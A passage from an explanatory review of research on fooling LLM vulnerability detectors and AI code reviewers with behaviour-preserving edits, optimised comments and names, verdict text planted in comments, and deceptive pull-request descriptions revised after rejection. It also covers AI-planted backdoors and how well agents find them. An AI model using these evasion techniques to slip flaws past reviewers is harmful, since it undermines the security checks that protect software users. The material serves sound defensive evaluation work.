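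Some of the flips could also be due to chance. Language models choose their words partly at random, and Sun and colleagues couldn't turn this off for GPT-5-mini. If a detector had an independent 5% chance of clearing a flagged function on each repeat reading, five readings would clear about 23% of flagged functions at least once without any edit. Rereading the unedited code five times would show how large this effect is. When the researchers adjusted the randomness for the older GPT-4o, the success rate changed by only 1.8 points, so chance probably isn't the main explanation.

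The compile failures matter less. Renaming flipped about 391 functions. Even if all of those were broken programs, the other four edits would still have flipped at least 1,230, or 33.4%.

### Comparing verdicts on the same code

All of these measures count only the cases where an edit makes a detector miss a vulnerability it had flagged. An edit can also make a detector flag a vulnerability it had missed, and if that happens about as often, the edit doesn't make vulnerabilities harder to detect overall.

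Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, counted changes in both directions. Each model reviewed 100 short vulnerable programs, first without comments and then with comments meant to mislead it. These are the results for DeepSeek Chat.

| | Found with misleading comments | Missed with misleading comments |
|---|---|---|
| Found without comments | 88 | 1 |
| Missed without comments | 5 | 6 |

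Detection rose from 89% to 93%, the opposite of what an attacker would want. McNemar's exact test estimates how easily such a change could arise by chance. It uses only the six programs whose result changed, leaving out the other 94. If the comments made no difference, each of those six was equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. Six tosses have 64 possible outcomes, seven of which have at most one head. Doubling 7/64, to include equally lopsided results in the other direction, gives a p-value of 0.219. Chance alone would therefore produce a split at least as lopsided as 5 to 1 about 22% of the time, well above the usual cut-off of 5%.

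By the same calculation, five changed verdicts in one direction and none in the other give p = 0.063, so a test needs at least six, all in the same direction, to reach the usual cut-off of 0.05. If comments hid five vulnerabilities in every hundred, a test as small as 100 programs could easily miss the effect.

Comparing each program with itself also guards against mistaking differences between programs for an effect of the comments. Thornton tried three more elaborate styles of comment on only 30 of the 100 programs. Those 30 were easier to begin with, which accounts for nearly all of the 2 to 11 points by which the comments seemed to raise detection when compared with the results for all 100.

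Testing many models or edits also makes false positives more likely. With eight independent comparisons and no real effects, there is about a one in three chance that at least one p-value will fall below the 5% cut-off. Gong and colleagues used McNemar's test with Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

### Small samples and confidence intervals

An edit may still have an effect when the p-value is above 5%. A confidence interval is more informative, because it gives a range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. For DeepSeek Chat, a simple 95% interval runs from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 9, so those comments could have a small harmful effect but probably not a large one.

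Gong and colleagues use the Wilson interval for a single percentage. The formula below gives its two endpoints, where p is the observed proportion, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

```
( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) ÷ ( 1 + z²/n )
```

In the earlier example, 50 of 70 flagged functions (71%) stayed flagged after every edit, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 81%. Two detectors that score 65% and 75% on samples of that size may be equally good. With 5,000 out of 7,000, the interval narrows to between 70.4% and 72.5%.

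The choice of method for calculating a confidence interval matters when the sample is very small. Thornton's scoring counted a vulnerability as found if the model's answer contained a relevant keyword, so a model might get credit for repeating a phrase from a comment. An audit found this in one of 14 answers, and the study gives an interval of 0% to 20.7% for the rate. The true rate can't be zero, since it happened once. The Wilson formula gives 1% to 31%, which better reflects the uncertainty in a sample of 14.

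The Wilson interval for GPT-5-mini's complete resistance of 55.96% is narrow, from 54.4% to 57.6%, because the sample is large. It accounts for chance in which functions were sampled, but not for wrong labels, broken edits or chance in preparing the edits, which can matter more. Sun and colleagues prepared the renaming edit for CodeAstra three times, from different sample functions, and its success rate averaged 80.7%, plus or minus 9.1 points. Sampling error alone on CodeAstra's 3,454 flagged functions would be about 1.3 points.

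## How detectors of vulnerable functions have done

Vulnerability detectors have mostly done badly against behaviour-preserving edits, but the published figures vary widely. GPT-4o was the most robust of seven models in one study and lost 87% of its detections in another. Much of that spread comes from how the testers made their edits and what they counted, so the figures mean little unless the reader knows how each study was designed.

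### Six detectors and five edits

Sun and colleagues measured the largest losses, using the 5,000 C and C++ functions described earlier. Three of their six detectors were open models small enough to attack directly: Llama 3.1 8B, StarCoder2-15B and CodeAstra, which its developer trained to find vulnerabilities. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B is also open, but a full direct attack on it needed a lot of computing, so they attacked it by transfer except in one renaming test. They could reach GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini only through OpenAI's service.

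Each of the five edits added a short text to the code as a variable's new name, the contents of a comment, or part of one of three kinds of inactive code. A search program chose the text to push a model's answer from "vulnerable" to "benign". For the transfer test, the researchers ran the search on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, and used the result unchanged against all six detectors. For the direct test, they ran the search on the detector being tested. They used one text per kind of edit for all the functions, without adapting it to particular vulnerabilities.

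The false alarms in this table come from a separate set of 500 functions labelled benign.

| Detector | Clean recall | False alarms | Complete resistance (transfer) | Complete resistance (direct access) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.04% | 16.8% | 0.32% | 0.13% |
| CodeAstra | 69.08% | 70.0% | 5.00% | 0.12% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 99.04% | not given | 12.28% | 9.61% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.42% | 11.0% | 0.62% | renaming only |
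| GPT-4o | 46.00% | 36.2% | 13.00% | no access |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.62% | 54.4% | 55.96% | no access |

Five of the six detectors kept 13% or less of their correct detections. CodeAstra did worst, keeping only 4 of 3,454 under direct attack. GPT-4o's recall fell from 46% to about 6%, even though the researchers had prepared the edits without using it.

Before the attack, CodeAstra flagged 69% of the vulnerable functions and 70% of the sound ones, so its verdict on this data carried essentially no information about vulnerability. Losing nearly all of its detections under attack therefore matters less than it seems. GPT-5-mini had the widest gap between the two rates, at about 19 percentage points, compared with 10 to 14 for Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o. Wrong labels in the data narrow these gaps, so the detectors are probably somewhat better than this. Sun and colleagues consider both CodeAstra and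 GPT-5-mini questionable as standalone gates.

GPT-5-mini's 55.96%, worked through in the previous section, is the one fairly encouraging result. It might only mean that text prepared on a small Qwen model transfers poorly to GPT-5-mini. When the researchers prepared the renaming text on the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B instead, its success rate rose only from 10.62% to 13.4%. This is some evidence of real robustness, but the test covered only one of the five edits. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the attack directly on GPT-5-mini, so 55.96% is an upper bound on its robustness.

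The instructions, which required every detector to return a verdict without an explanation, may also have favoured GPT-5-mini. As a reasoning model, it could still work through the problem before answering, whereas the other five had to answer more or less at once. The test included no other reasoning model, so it is hard to say whether this accounts for the difference.

StarCoder2's result depended heavily on a single edit. Under transfer, that edit flipped 86.83% of its detections, while the other four together flipped at most 7.07%. If the test had left that edit out, the measured complete resistance would have been at least 92.9% instead of 12.28%.

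The researchers compared transfer and direct access for five edits on three models, and the transferred text was the stronger attack in five of those 15 comparisons. On Llama, for example, the comment edit flipped 64.50% of detections with the transferred text and 42.01% with text prepared on Llama itself. They guess that direct access sometimes does worse because the search gets stuck on a poor solution. A code author who has the weights can use both texts, so a detector's worst case is at least as bad as the lower of its two figures in the table.

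### Optimised and unoptimised text

Programmers routinely rename variables and add comments with no intent to deceive, so a test needs to measure how often such edits change a detector's verdict by accident. Sun and colleagues ran two comparisons that measure this.

For the comment edit, the researchers also tried random text of the same length in the same position. It flipped 13.2% of detections, while the optimised text flipped 91.5%, so the difference comes from the choice of text. The 91.5% appears to be the result for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a larger model from the same family as the one the researchers used to prepare the text, which probably helped. On the other five detectors, the same comment edit flipped between 4.00% and 78.60% of detections.

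Renaming had a much smaller effect. Random new names flipped 7% to 30% of detections, depending on the detector. Names optimised against a different model flipped 1.31% to 34.66%, about the same range, so an author without access to the detector gained little or nothing from optimising a name. Direct access raised the rate sharply for some detectors, from 26.94% to 92.60% on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and from 4.72% to 85.41% on CodeAstra, but the rate reached only 16.27% on StarCoder2.

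So optimised comments are far more dangerous than ordinary ones, but the same is true of renaming only when whoever makes the edit has the model's weights. Unoptimised text can also do a lot of damage if it addresses the model. When the researchers put a ready-made verdict into a comment, 55% to 99% of detections flipped. They treat this as a separate weakness because it works by imitating the expected output and has little to do with how well the model understands code.

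### Attackers who see only the detector's answers

The search that Sun and colleagues used needs access to the inner workings of some model, whereas SVulAttack, the method Jiang, Huang and colleagues present in *Shield broken* (2026), needs only the detector's label, without a confidence score. It estimates which statements most affect the label, then looks for a combination of behaviour-preserving changes that alters it. Against LineVul, a detector from the CodeBERT generation, its attack success rate was 49.0%. The researchers report this as an improvement of 150.0% and 240.3% over two earlier label-only methods, which implies success rates of about 20% and 14% for those. They also tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 nano and Claude Sonnet 4. The 49.0% shouldn't be assumed to hold for those models, which are far larger than LineVul and work differently.

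In *AdvCodeGen*, Jung, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each vulnerable function according to one of 19 rules meant to preserve behaviour. If the detector still flagged the result, the system tried again, for up to four rounds. They tested the attack on six models they had trained to detect vulnerabilities (CodeT5, CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UniXcoder, StarCoder2 and CodeGen2.5), using the BigVul and Devign datasets.

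The average success rate was 51.18%, and the highest was 81.51%, for StarCoder2 on BigVul. Four older methods averaged between 11.44% and 16.64%. (The paper's definition of success doesn't say whether it leaves out functions that the detector missed to begin with. It presumably does, because one older method scored under 1% on a model that had missed about a third of the vulnerable functions unedited.)

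The new method was generally stronger than ALERT, the renaming method from 2022, but GraphCodeBERT was the exception. On BigVul, the new method fooled it only 14.37% of the time, compared with 52.07% for ALERT.

Jung and colleagues also asked a language model to transform the code without mentioning detectors, and this flipped 33.94%. Explicitly asking it to evade detectors flipped slightly fewer, 30.21%. The first result is also worrying because it suggests that an honest programmer who has an AI tidy up code could accidentally hide an existing vulnerability from these detectors.

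These rates are probably too high, though, because the evidence that the rewrites preserve behaviour is fairly thin. BigVul and Devign have no tests to run, so during the attack the researchers checked only that the code still parsed. They then applied their rules to 160 small C++ programs that do have tests. All 160 passed after one rewrite, but 11 (6.9%) failed after four. The failure rate could well be higher for functions from real projects, which are messier.

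At least one of the rules, as printed, can change a program's behaviour. It turns an `if` into a `switch` whose main branch runs only when the condition equals 1, but in C any nonzero value counts as true. A condition of 5 would therefore run the main branch in the original code but not in the rewritten code.

The choice of dataset made an even bigger difference. Adding redundant brackets to an expression flipped roughly half of the detections for five of the six models on BigVul, but only 0% to 14% on Devign. The brackets alone probably don't explain the BigVul figure. GPT-4o-mini rewrites the whole function for each edit, so it may also have changed the layout or other details. The models trained on BigVul may also have learned patterns specific to that dataset. Ding and colleagues cite a check in which only about a quarter of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels were correct. CodeT5 found 94%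 of the functions with that label, and since most of the labels were wrong, it must have picked up on something other than vulnerabilities.

### Why a small average drop doesn't limit the worst case

In an earlier test, code edits had barely affected UniXcoder, one of the six models that Jung and colleagues attacked. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2025) applied four kinds of restructuring edit to 23,144 functions, one edit in one place at a time, producing 48,182 edited copies. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of vulnerable functions a model flags and the share of sound functions it clears, and UniXcoder's fell by only 0.1% on average. But Jung and colleagues fooled it on 72.09% of detections on BigVul and 27.56% on Devign.

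Both results can be right because they measure different things. An average shows how a typical edit affects a typical function, but an author who wants to hide a vulnerability needs only one edit that works on one function, and can discard the edits that fail.

Suppose a detector flags 50 of 100 vulnerable functions. Each of five edits hides ten of those 50 and, by chance, makes the detector flag ten it had missed. Recall is 50% after every edit, so the average drop is zero. But if each edit hides a different ten, an author who can try all five can hide all 50, so complete resistance is zero. Real edits overlap more than this, as they did for GPT-5-mini, but the average drop doesn't measure how much.

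Searching for a comment that works widens the gap further. If one comment in a thousand would flip a given verdict, a tester who tries one random comment on each function will succeed 0.1% of the time. An author who can try 5,000 comments on one function has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). The best evidence that this happens in practice is the 13.2% and 91.5% that Sun and colleagues measured for random and optimised comments on the same detector and functions.

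Searching alone does not explain the UniXcoder discrepancy. Each group trained its own copy of the model, and Li, Qi and colleagues used better-labelled data. Jung and colleagues also reported results for single rewrites with no retries, and changing a `for` loop to a `while` loop flipped 71.43% of UniXcoder's detections on BigVul. Li, Qi and colleagues made nearly the same kind of edit. The training data and GPT-4o-mini's rewriting probably matter at least as much as the difference between average and worst-case results.

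GPT-4o shows a similar contrast. Alongside their survey, Wu and colleagues tested the robustness of six large models and a UniXcoder they had trained on BigVul. They made six kinds of change to 400 C and C++ functions, half of them vulnerable. The changes, such as giving a function a misleading name, make safe code look vulnerable or vulnerable code look safe without changing whether it is vulnerable. Some add code that runs, so not all of them strictly preserve semantics. This is the average change in accuracy, relative to accuracy on the unedited code.

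| Model | Mean relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −4.4% |
| UniXcoder | −6.1% |
| o3 | −13.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | −14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −14.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | −18.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −19.1% |

These figures are changes in accuracy, some of them measured on sound functions, so they are not comparable with attack success rates. GPT-4o ranks first here, but a slightly earlier version lost 87% of its detections under the five edits used by Sun and colleagues. It also ranks first partly because its accuracy was low to begin with. Wu and colleagues note that it did poorly on some of the sound functions even before the code was changed. Some losses were much larger than these averages, with some models losing more than half of their accuracy under individual code changes.

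A good score on unedited code didn't predict robustness either. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest such score of the six large models and the largest drop. The reasoning models among them (o3, Qwen3 and Gemini) did no better than the others, although every model was told to analyse the code step by step, which may have narrowed the difference. This is some evidence against the idea that GPT-5-mini held up because it reasons before it answers.

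### Whether detectors rely on surface features

Sun and colleagues take their results to mean that detectors respond much more to text that never runs than to what the program does. One fixed text worked on thousands of unrelated functions, which would be odd if the detector were following each function's logic. The effect also didn't depend on the exact wording of the instructions. When the researchers replaced them with a one-line question, two of the edits still flipped over 97% of detections.

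Ordinary edits can also make detectors perform worse. Li, Qi and colleagues found that deleting line breaks, which does not affect any vulnerability, lowered the performance of a model called PDBERT by about 6.9%. In the test by Wu and colleagues, misleading function names lowered the accuracy of both the large models and UniXcoder.

Other evidence suggests that the models don't rely mainly on names. When Li, Qi and colleagues replaced every variable name and text string with a placeholder such as `VAR0`, balanced accuracy fell by only 1% on average, whereas models that relied mainly on names should have done far worse. Some verdicts did depend on the names or strings, since the models raised fewer false alarms and missed more vulnerabilities, but these changes again offset each other in the average. Wu and colleagues likewise found that giving variables alarming names mostly didn't change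 the verdict, though it would have misled a simple keyword detector.

Studies of obfuscation, the deliberate scrambling of code to make it hard to read, show that strong models can work out what a program does without helpful names. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) had seven models translate short programs into Python, then ran the translations to check them. The scrambling methods included meaningless names and branches that never run. GPT-4.1 translated 92.9% of the plain programs correctly and 90.0% of the scrambled ones. Qwen3-Coder-30B's score rose slightly, from 88.3% to 90.5%, and that of a smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, rose from 53.9% to 67.2%. The score of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the model on which Sun and colleagues prepared their edits, fell from 71.8% to 59.6%.

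This shows that the stronger models can understand code beyond its surface features, at least on short, well-known exercises where the input included the exercise's prompt. It doesn't show that they do so when looking for vulnerabilities. Many vulnerabilities consist of a missing check, and a model can translate a function correctly without noticing that a check is missing.

Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which obfuscation sometimes hurt detection and sometimes helped it, depending on how it changed the surface cues. One would expect it to help if some of the original names or comments had been misleading the detector. Sun and colleagues saw a similar improvement when they deleted comments and preprocessor lines from otherwise unedited code. Llama 3.1 8B then flagged 133 more vulnerable functions, but its false alarm rate also rose from 16.8% to 18.0%, so part of the gain may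 just come from flagging more functions overall.

As the previous section explained, a detector described as "relying on surface features" may have reacted only to the wording and never found the vulnerability, or it may have found the vulnerability before the added text overrode that finding. The difference matters a great deal to a project choosing a detector. Making the detector's verdicts more stable would only make its guesses more consistent in the first case, whereas in the second it has a real ability worth protecting.

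The published results don't settle which of these is more common. Sun and colleagues found that every sound function a detector had cleared stayed cleared after the edits, on all five detectors they checked. They took this as a sign that the edits specifically hide vulnerabilities. But they had chosen the text to push verdicts towards "benign", so functions already labelled benign would be expected to keep that label under either explanation.

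The check leaves out the sound functions that each detector had wrongly flagged (272 for GPT-5-mini and 350 for CodeAstra), though these would be more informative. If the edits clear false alarms as easily as they hide real vulnerabilities, the detector probably wasn't distinguishing vulnerable code from sound code. CodeAstra's near-identical rates on the two suggest that it wasn't, but the question seems open for GPT-5-mini.

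### How far the results carry over

All of these detectors judged single functions without the surrounding project, and it isn't clear whether more context would help. Sun and colleagues found that longer functions were slightly harder to disguise, perhaps because a short piece of added text has less influence when there is more code. But the correlation was very weak (between −0.17 and −0.02, depending on the detector), and the functions had at most about 4,000 tokens, so the result gives little reason to expect length alone to protect against disguise.

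The optimised texts in the attack by Sun and colleagues often look strange, especially as variable names. A style checker or a project's naming rules might reject them before any model reads the code, and the success rates do not account for such checks. These checks would help much less against the rewrites by Jung and colleagues, which resemble ordinary code, although the evidence that those rewrites preserve behaviour is weaker.

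The August 2025 version of GPT-5-mini is among the newest models in these studies, and the leading models of late 2026 are well ahead of it. The rise from GPT-4o's 13% to GPT-5-mini's 56% is weak evidence that current models are safer still, because it is only two points from one study, and Wu and colleagues found GPT-4o more robust than several models released after it. Anyone who depends on a current detector would have to test it.

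A more recent benchmark, *ALIBI* (2026), shows how such a test could avoid some of the problems above. It turns real security fixes into self-contained programming tasks and has a model write new vulnerable code for each, so the detector can't simply recognise a famous function. Of the 184 tasks, 39 were dropped because the model never produced code that would build, and another 17 because a judge found the code broken or not vulnerable. The clean and attacked versions differ only in one comment, and the success rate counts only vulnerabilities that the detector had found before the attack. This careful filtering leaves a small sample of at most 128 cases per detector, and fewer after excluding the vulnerabilities it missed before the attack.

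## How reviewers of comments and whole pull requests have done

The optimised comments that were so effective in Sun and colleagues' tests often look strange to a human reader. Someone who wants to mislead a reviewer could instead write an ordinary comment claiming that the code is safe. Thornton tested such comments in February 2026 and found no significant effect on any of eight models.

### Readable comments that claim the code is safe

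Thornton wrote 100 short programs for this test, 50 in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java. Each contains one known vulnerability that static analysis tools could detect. Each program comes in two versions, one with comments falsely describing the code as safe and one without. Failed requests left Sonar Pro with 75 usable pairs, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini with 99 each.

| Model | Found without comments | Found with misleading comments | Newly missed | Newly found |
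|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

The lowest p-value is 0.219, calculated earlier for DeepSeek Chat. Across all eight models, 48 results changed from found to missed and 53 from missed to found, so on average the comments did not help an attacker.

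The average doesn't show how much the models differed, though. With the comments added, the five commercial models missed 1% to 7% of the vulnerabilities they had found without them, while the three open models at the bottom of the table missed 14% to 23%. Thornton's conclusion that the open models are just as robust as the commercial ones is true only of the net change, which offsets newly missed vulnerabilities with newly found ones. An author who could try a program on DeepSeek-Coder-V2 beforehand would care about the 12 vulnerabilities it newly missed and could ignore the 17 it newly found.

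It isn't clear how many of these verdict changes the comments caused. Each model reviewed each version once, at a setting that leaves some randomness in its answers, so a second review of the uncommented program might also have given some different verdicts. Thornton argues that leading models give nearly the same answer every time at this setting. That seems plausible for Claude Opus 4.6, which changed its verdict on one program, but less so for DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which did so on 29.

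When choosing among these models, their recall on code without comments matters more than the effect of the comments. The open models missed 28% to 47% of the vulnerabilities when there were no comments, and adding the comments changed no model's detection rate by more than about five points.

The test has several limits. One person wrote all 100 programs. Each is short and has a single flaw that static analysis can find, which probably makes it an easy case. A comment may have more influence when the flaw is subtle and the model is unsure. Every program is vulnerable, so the test doesn't measure false alarms.

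The keyword scoring described earlier could also hide some harm, because a model could get credit for naming the flaw even if it then dismissed it.

Thornton wrote the comments in advance and never revised them in response to a model's answers, so the result applies to an author who has one attempt and no feedback.

### Why other tests report much higher success

Sun and colleagues found that optimised comments flipped 91.5% of one detector's correct verdicts. Their models, code samples, instructions and way of choosing the text all differed from Thornton's, and any of these differences could explain part of the gap between the two studies' results.

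*ALIBI* is more informative because it tested fixed and revised comments on the same four detectors. Comments revised in response to a detector's explanations hid 91.2% to 100% of the vulnerabilities it had flagged. A single fixed comment hid 2.6% to 17.3%, close to the 1% to 23% in Thornton's data. So a null result for fixed comments and a very high success rate for revised ones can both be right, even for the same model.

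Some of the advantage of revised comments comes from having more attempts. The fixed comment got one try per vulnerability, while the revised ones got up to 60, starting with a batch of ten. If ten tries with the fixed comment were independent, they would hide about 23%, 48%, 67% and 85% of the vulnerabilities from the four detectors. The first batch of tailored comments hid 43%, 63%, 82% and 100%. Real retries would often hide the same vulnerabilities, so they would hide fewer in total than independent ones. Tailoring therefore seems to add at least about 15 points beyond repetition alone.

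Chance also played some part. Before anyone added a comment, one detector flagged 105 of the 125 programs in the main experiment and 98 of the same 125 in the fixed-comment experiment. At least seven of its verdicts therefore changed without any edit to the programs.

The four detectors also run on small or older models, the strongest of which is GPT-4o. Gong and colleagues tried revised comments on reviewers built on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and the attack succeeded in only two of 159 cases against each. These reviewers could read the whole project, and the Sonnet 5 reviewer ran tests on the code. This is good evidence of progress, but the attacker had at most five attempts per case, so the results aren't directly comparable with those in *ALIBI*.

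### The same code under different descriptions

In a pull request, the author can also make claims in the title and description. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) reports that the review tools PR-Agent and CodeRabbit both pass this text to the model along with the code. A misleading description isn't part of the program, so it leaves the program's behaviour unchanged and can be tested in the same way as a comment.

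In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale. They reversed 150 real security fixes, which restored the old vulnerabilities, and paired each reversal with 15 kinds of deceptive description to make 2,250 pull requests. Two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, reviewed them all, and the researchers dropped every pull request that both models had rejected, which left 1,062.

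Eight reviewers, including those two, then judged the remaining pull requests. They could read files and search the project, and their instructions were to do an ordinary code review, with no mention of security. The code change stayed the same while the description varied, so a difference in verdict must come from the description or from chance.

The three strongest reviewers, built on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5, rejected about 70% or more of the harmful changes under every kind of description. The weaker ones rejected fewer than 40% under some descriptions. These changes were relatively hard cases.

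Reviewers caught deceptive descriptions more often when they could check the claims against the submitted code. When a claim depended on something they couldn't see, the weaker reviewers often accepted it. One kind of description fooled GLM-5 more than any other. Of the changes GLM-5 approved with that kind of description, it rejected over 80% when the same code came with a different one. This suggests that it could recognise most of that code as unacceptable, and often approved it only because of the description.

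More investigation didn't reliably lead to better verdicts. GPT-5.5 used its tools heavily, while Claude Opus 4.7 used them much less and did about as well. DeepSeek V4-Flash typically took the most steps and was still in the weaker group. The two best reviewers also differed in how often their reviews called out the deception. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about a quarter of its reviews, and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%.

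Reviewers sometimes reject a change without understanding the danger. Melo and colleagues separately counted how often a reviewer both rejected a change and gave the security problem as its reason. For SQL injection, where an attacker slips database commands into an input field, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each did so more than 80% of the time. For use-after-free errors, where a program uses memory it has already released, Claude Opus 4.7 did so 30% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 20% of the time. The reviewers often described the programming error correctly but didn't say how an attacker could exploit it. Such a rejection is enough to block a merge, but a maintainer might take the error for a minor bug and override the rejection.

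### What the rejection rates leave out

The filtering makes all the rejection rates in *SEVRA-BENCH* lower than they would be on the full set. A reviewer that rejected 70% of the retained pull requests and all 1,188 of the dropped ones would have an overall rejection rate of 86%. The filtering particularly lowers the rates of the two small models, because every retained pull request had fooled at least one of them. Their rejection rates on those first readings therefore can't add up to more than 100%, so their low scores are partly a result of the design.

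None of the 15 kinds of description describes the change honestly. The benchmark can therefore compare one deception with another, but it can't measure how many changes a reviewer would have rejected if the author had told the truth. In tests of detectors, clean recall provides this baseline.

The benchmark also contains no sound pull requests, so a reviewer that rejected everything would rank first. Some models come close to doing this. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) gave models vulnerable files and their fixed versions, with neutral instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 97.4% of the vulnerable files but cleared only 4.3% of the fixed ones. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 95.7% and cleared 12.0%.

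Some of the fixed files may have contained other real defects, which would make those alarms correct. But when the researchers compared the models' explanations with the actual vulnerabilities, between 46% and 71% of the correct verdicts were based on an unrelated problem. A model can therefore have a high detection rate without finding most of the actual vulnerabilities.

The results for Sonnet 5 are more reassuring. The standard Sonnet 5 reviewer approved all 33 genuine security fixes that Gong and colleagues showed it. Because the sample is small, the 95% Wilson interval for its false-rejection rate still extends to about 10%.

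*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites experiments by Shahriar and colleagues in which information about a piece of code, such as who wrote it, swayed all eight models tested. It mainly changed how willing a model was to flag code, and had less effect on how well the model told vulnerable code from sound code. If pull request descriptions work the same way, a reassuring one would reduce both false alarms and correct ones. A reviewer that resisted such descriptions might simply object to most code, which is another reason to include sound examples when testing reviewers.

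Melo and colleagues report a separate rejection rate for each kind of description, so their figures understate how often an author could get a change accepted by trying several. They don't report how many changes a reviewer rejected under every description, which would be the equivalent of complete resistance.

### Authors who revise after a rejection

Melo and colleagues excluded authors who change their description after reading a review. Alexopoulos and colleagues, whose work Spinellis described in the article mentioned earlier, found that such authors could get 32 of 33 known vulnerabilities past two widely used review tools. They also found that descriptions were ineffective when authors did not revise them in response to reviews.

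Gong and colleagues later tried the same approach on newer reviewers, where it worked much less often, in 13 of 159 cases (8.2%) with Sonnet 5 and two (1.3%) with GPT-5.5. Better models probably explain much of the drop, and the Sonnet 5 reviewer's ability to test the code may also have mattered. Gong and colleagues also counted a success only if a working exploit confirmed it. Their limit of five attempts probably doesn't explain the drop, because all 17 earlier successes against one of the tools, Claude Code, took no more than four revisions. The earlier result of 32 out of 33 is therefore a poor guide to the best current reviewers, though it may still describe tools that run on older models.

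Authors who revised the code itself had more success, getting reviewers to approve code that was still exploitable in 20.8% of the 159 cases with Sonnet 5 and 15.7% with GPT-5.5. These revisions change what the program does, so they are not behaviour-preserving. A reviewer could give the same verdict on every behaviour-preserving rewrite of a program and still approve one of these revisions.

The 95% intervals, 15.2% to 27.7% for Sonnet 5 and 10.9% to 22.2% for GPT-5.5, overlap a good deal, so the data don't clearly show that GPT-5.5 is the safer choice. Ten of Sonnet 5's 33 failures were also ordinary misses in the first round, before the author had received any feedback.

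### Newly planted backdoors

Most of the pull requests in these studies reintroduce a flaw that somebody once made by mistake. There is little evidence on newly planted backdoors, perhaps partly because researchers have few real cases to study. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, describe backdoor injections in open-source projects as relatively uncommon. They had only 13 backdoored commits (saved sets of changes) to test their detection tool, which runs programs and doesn't use an AI reviewer.

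Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) ran the closest test of AI reviewers in *PRWeaver*. They had an AI agent plant 208 weaknesses in ten open-source projects, nearly all written in Python, and confirmed each weakness with a working exploit. Six combinations of review tool and model caught between 42% and 79% of the weaknesses when each arrived as a single pull request. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught the most (95% interval 73% to 84%). Detection fell when reviewers had to judge the harmful changes together with genuine ones.

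The review tool mattered as well as the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 56%, 61% or 67% of the single pull requests, depending on which of three tools it ran in. Testing a model on its own may therefore be a poor way to judge a product built on it.

These figures are somewhat uncertain. An AI agent wrote the attacks, which may differ from what a human insider would write. DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the models under test, also judged whether each review had identified the weakness, though it wasn't told which model had written the review. The detection rates also don't measure how often the reviewers would flag harmless changes.

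In one case, a reviewer accurately described the two changes that together created the weakness, but took them for deliberate compromises between security and convenience and did not flag them. Names and comments had little to do with this failure, since the reviewer understood each change but misjudged their combined effect.

Something similar happened in a test on compiled programs, which contain no comments and few of the names the programmer chose. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (*We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, 2026) planted backdoors in server software and gave AI agents the compiled files with tools to analyse them. In one program, Claude Opus 4.6 found the place where the backdoor ran commands, but treated it as a normal feature and never checked where the commands came from. It found 49% of the backdoors, the best result at the time. Across the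 models, agents reported problems in clean programs 28% of the time.

Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the results page for the same benchmark, shows how much false alarm rates vary between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also found 49%, with a false alarm rate of 17%. A version of GPT-5.2 built for coding found 46% with no false alarms, which would make it much more useful in practice. But the benchmark has only 33 tasks, some of which test other skills, and the page doesn't list the newest models. Compiled code is also much harder to read than source code, so these rates don't show how well a model would review pull requests.

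There is even less evidence from real backdoors. In 2024, someone hid one in XZ Utils, a compression library that many other programs depend on. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini on this case. Each model summarised the differences between a clean compiled version and the compromised one, then judged from the summaries whether the update was malicious. GPT-5 recognised it as malicious from either model's summaries. GPT-5 mini did so only from GPT-5's summaries, and called the update benign when using its own. This is a single famous case, and both models may have seen it in training.

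These tests show that reviewers already miss many backdoors, but not how many more they would miss after semantics-preserving edits, because no test gave a reviewer the same planted backdoor both with and without such edits.

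## Defence by removing or standardising what the author controls

A project can stop many edits from influencing a reviewer by removing them before the model reads the code. Normalisation does this by rewriting every submission into a standard form. If two versions of a program become identical after normalisation, the model's verdicts on them can differ only by chance. This holds for any model, however good the attack on it. The verdict can still be wrong, because the standard form may leave out something the reviewer needed.

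### Normalising a small function

This C function works out a delivery fee.

```c
/* Delivery is free only above the limit. */
int delivery_fee(int order_total, int free_limit) {
#ifdef OLD_RATES
    return 7;
#endif
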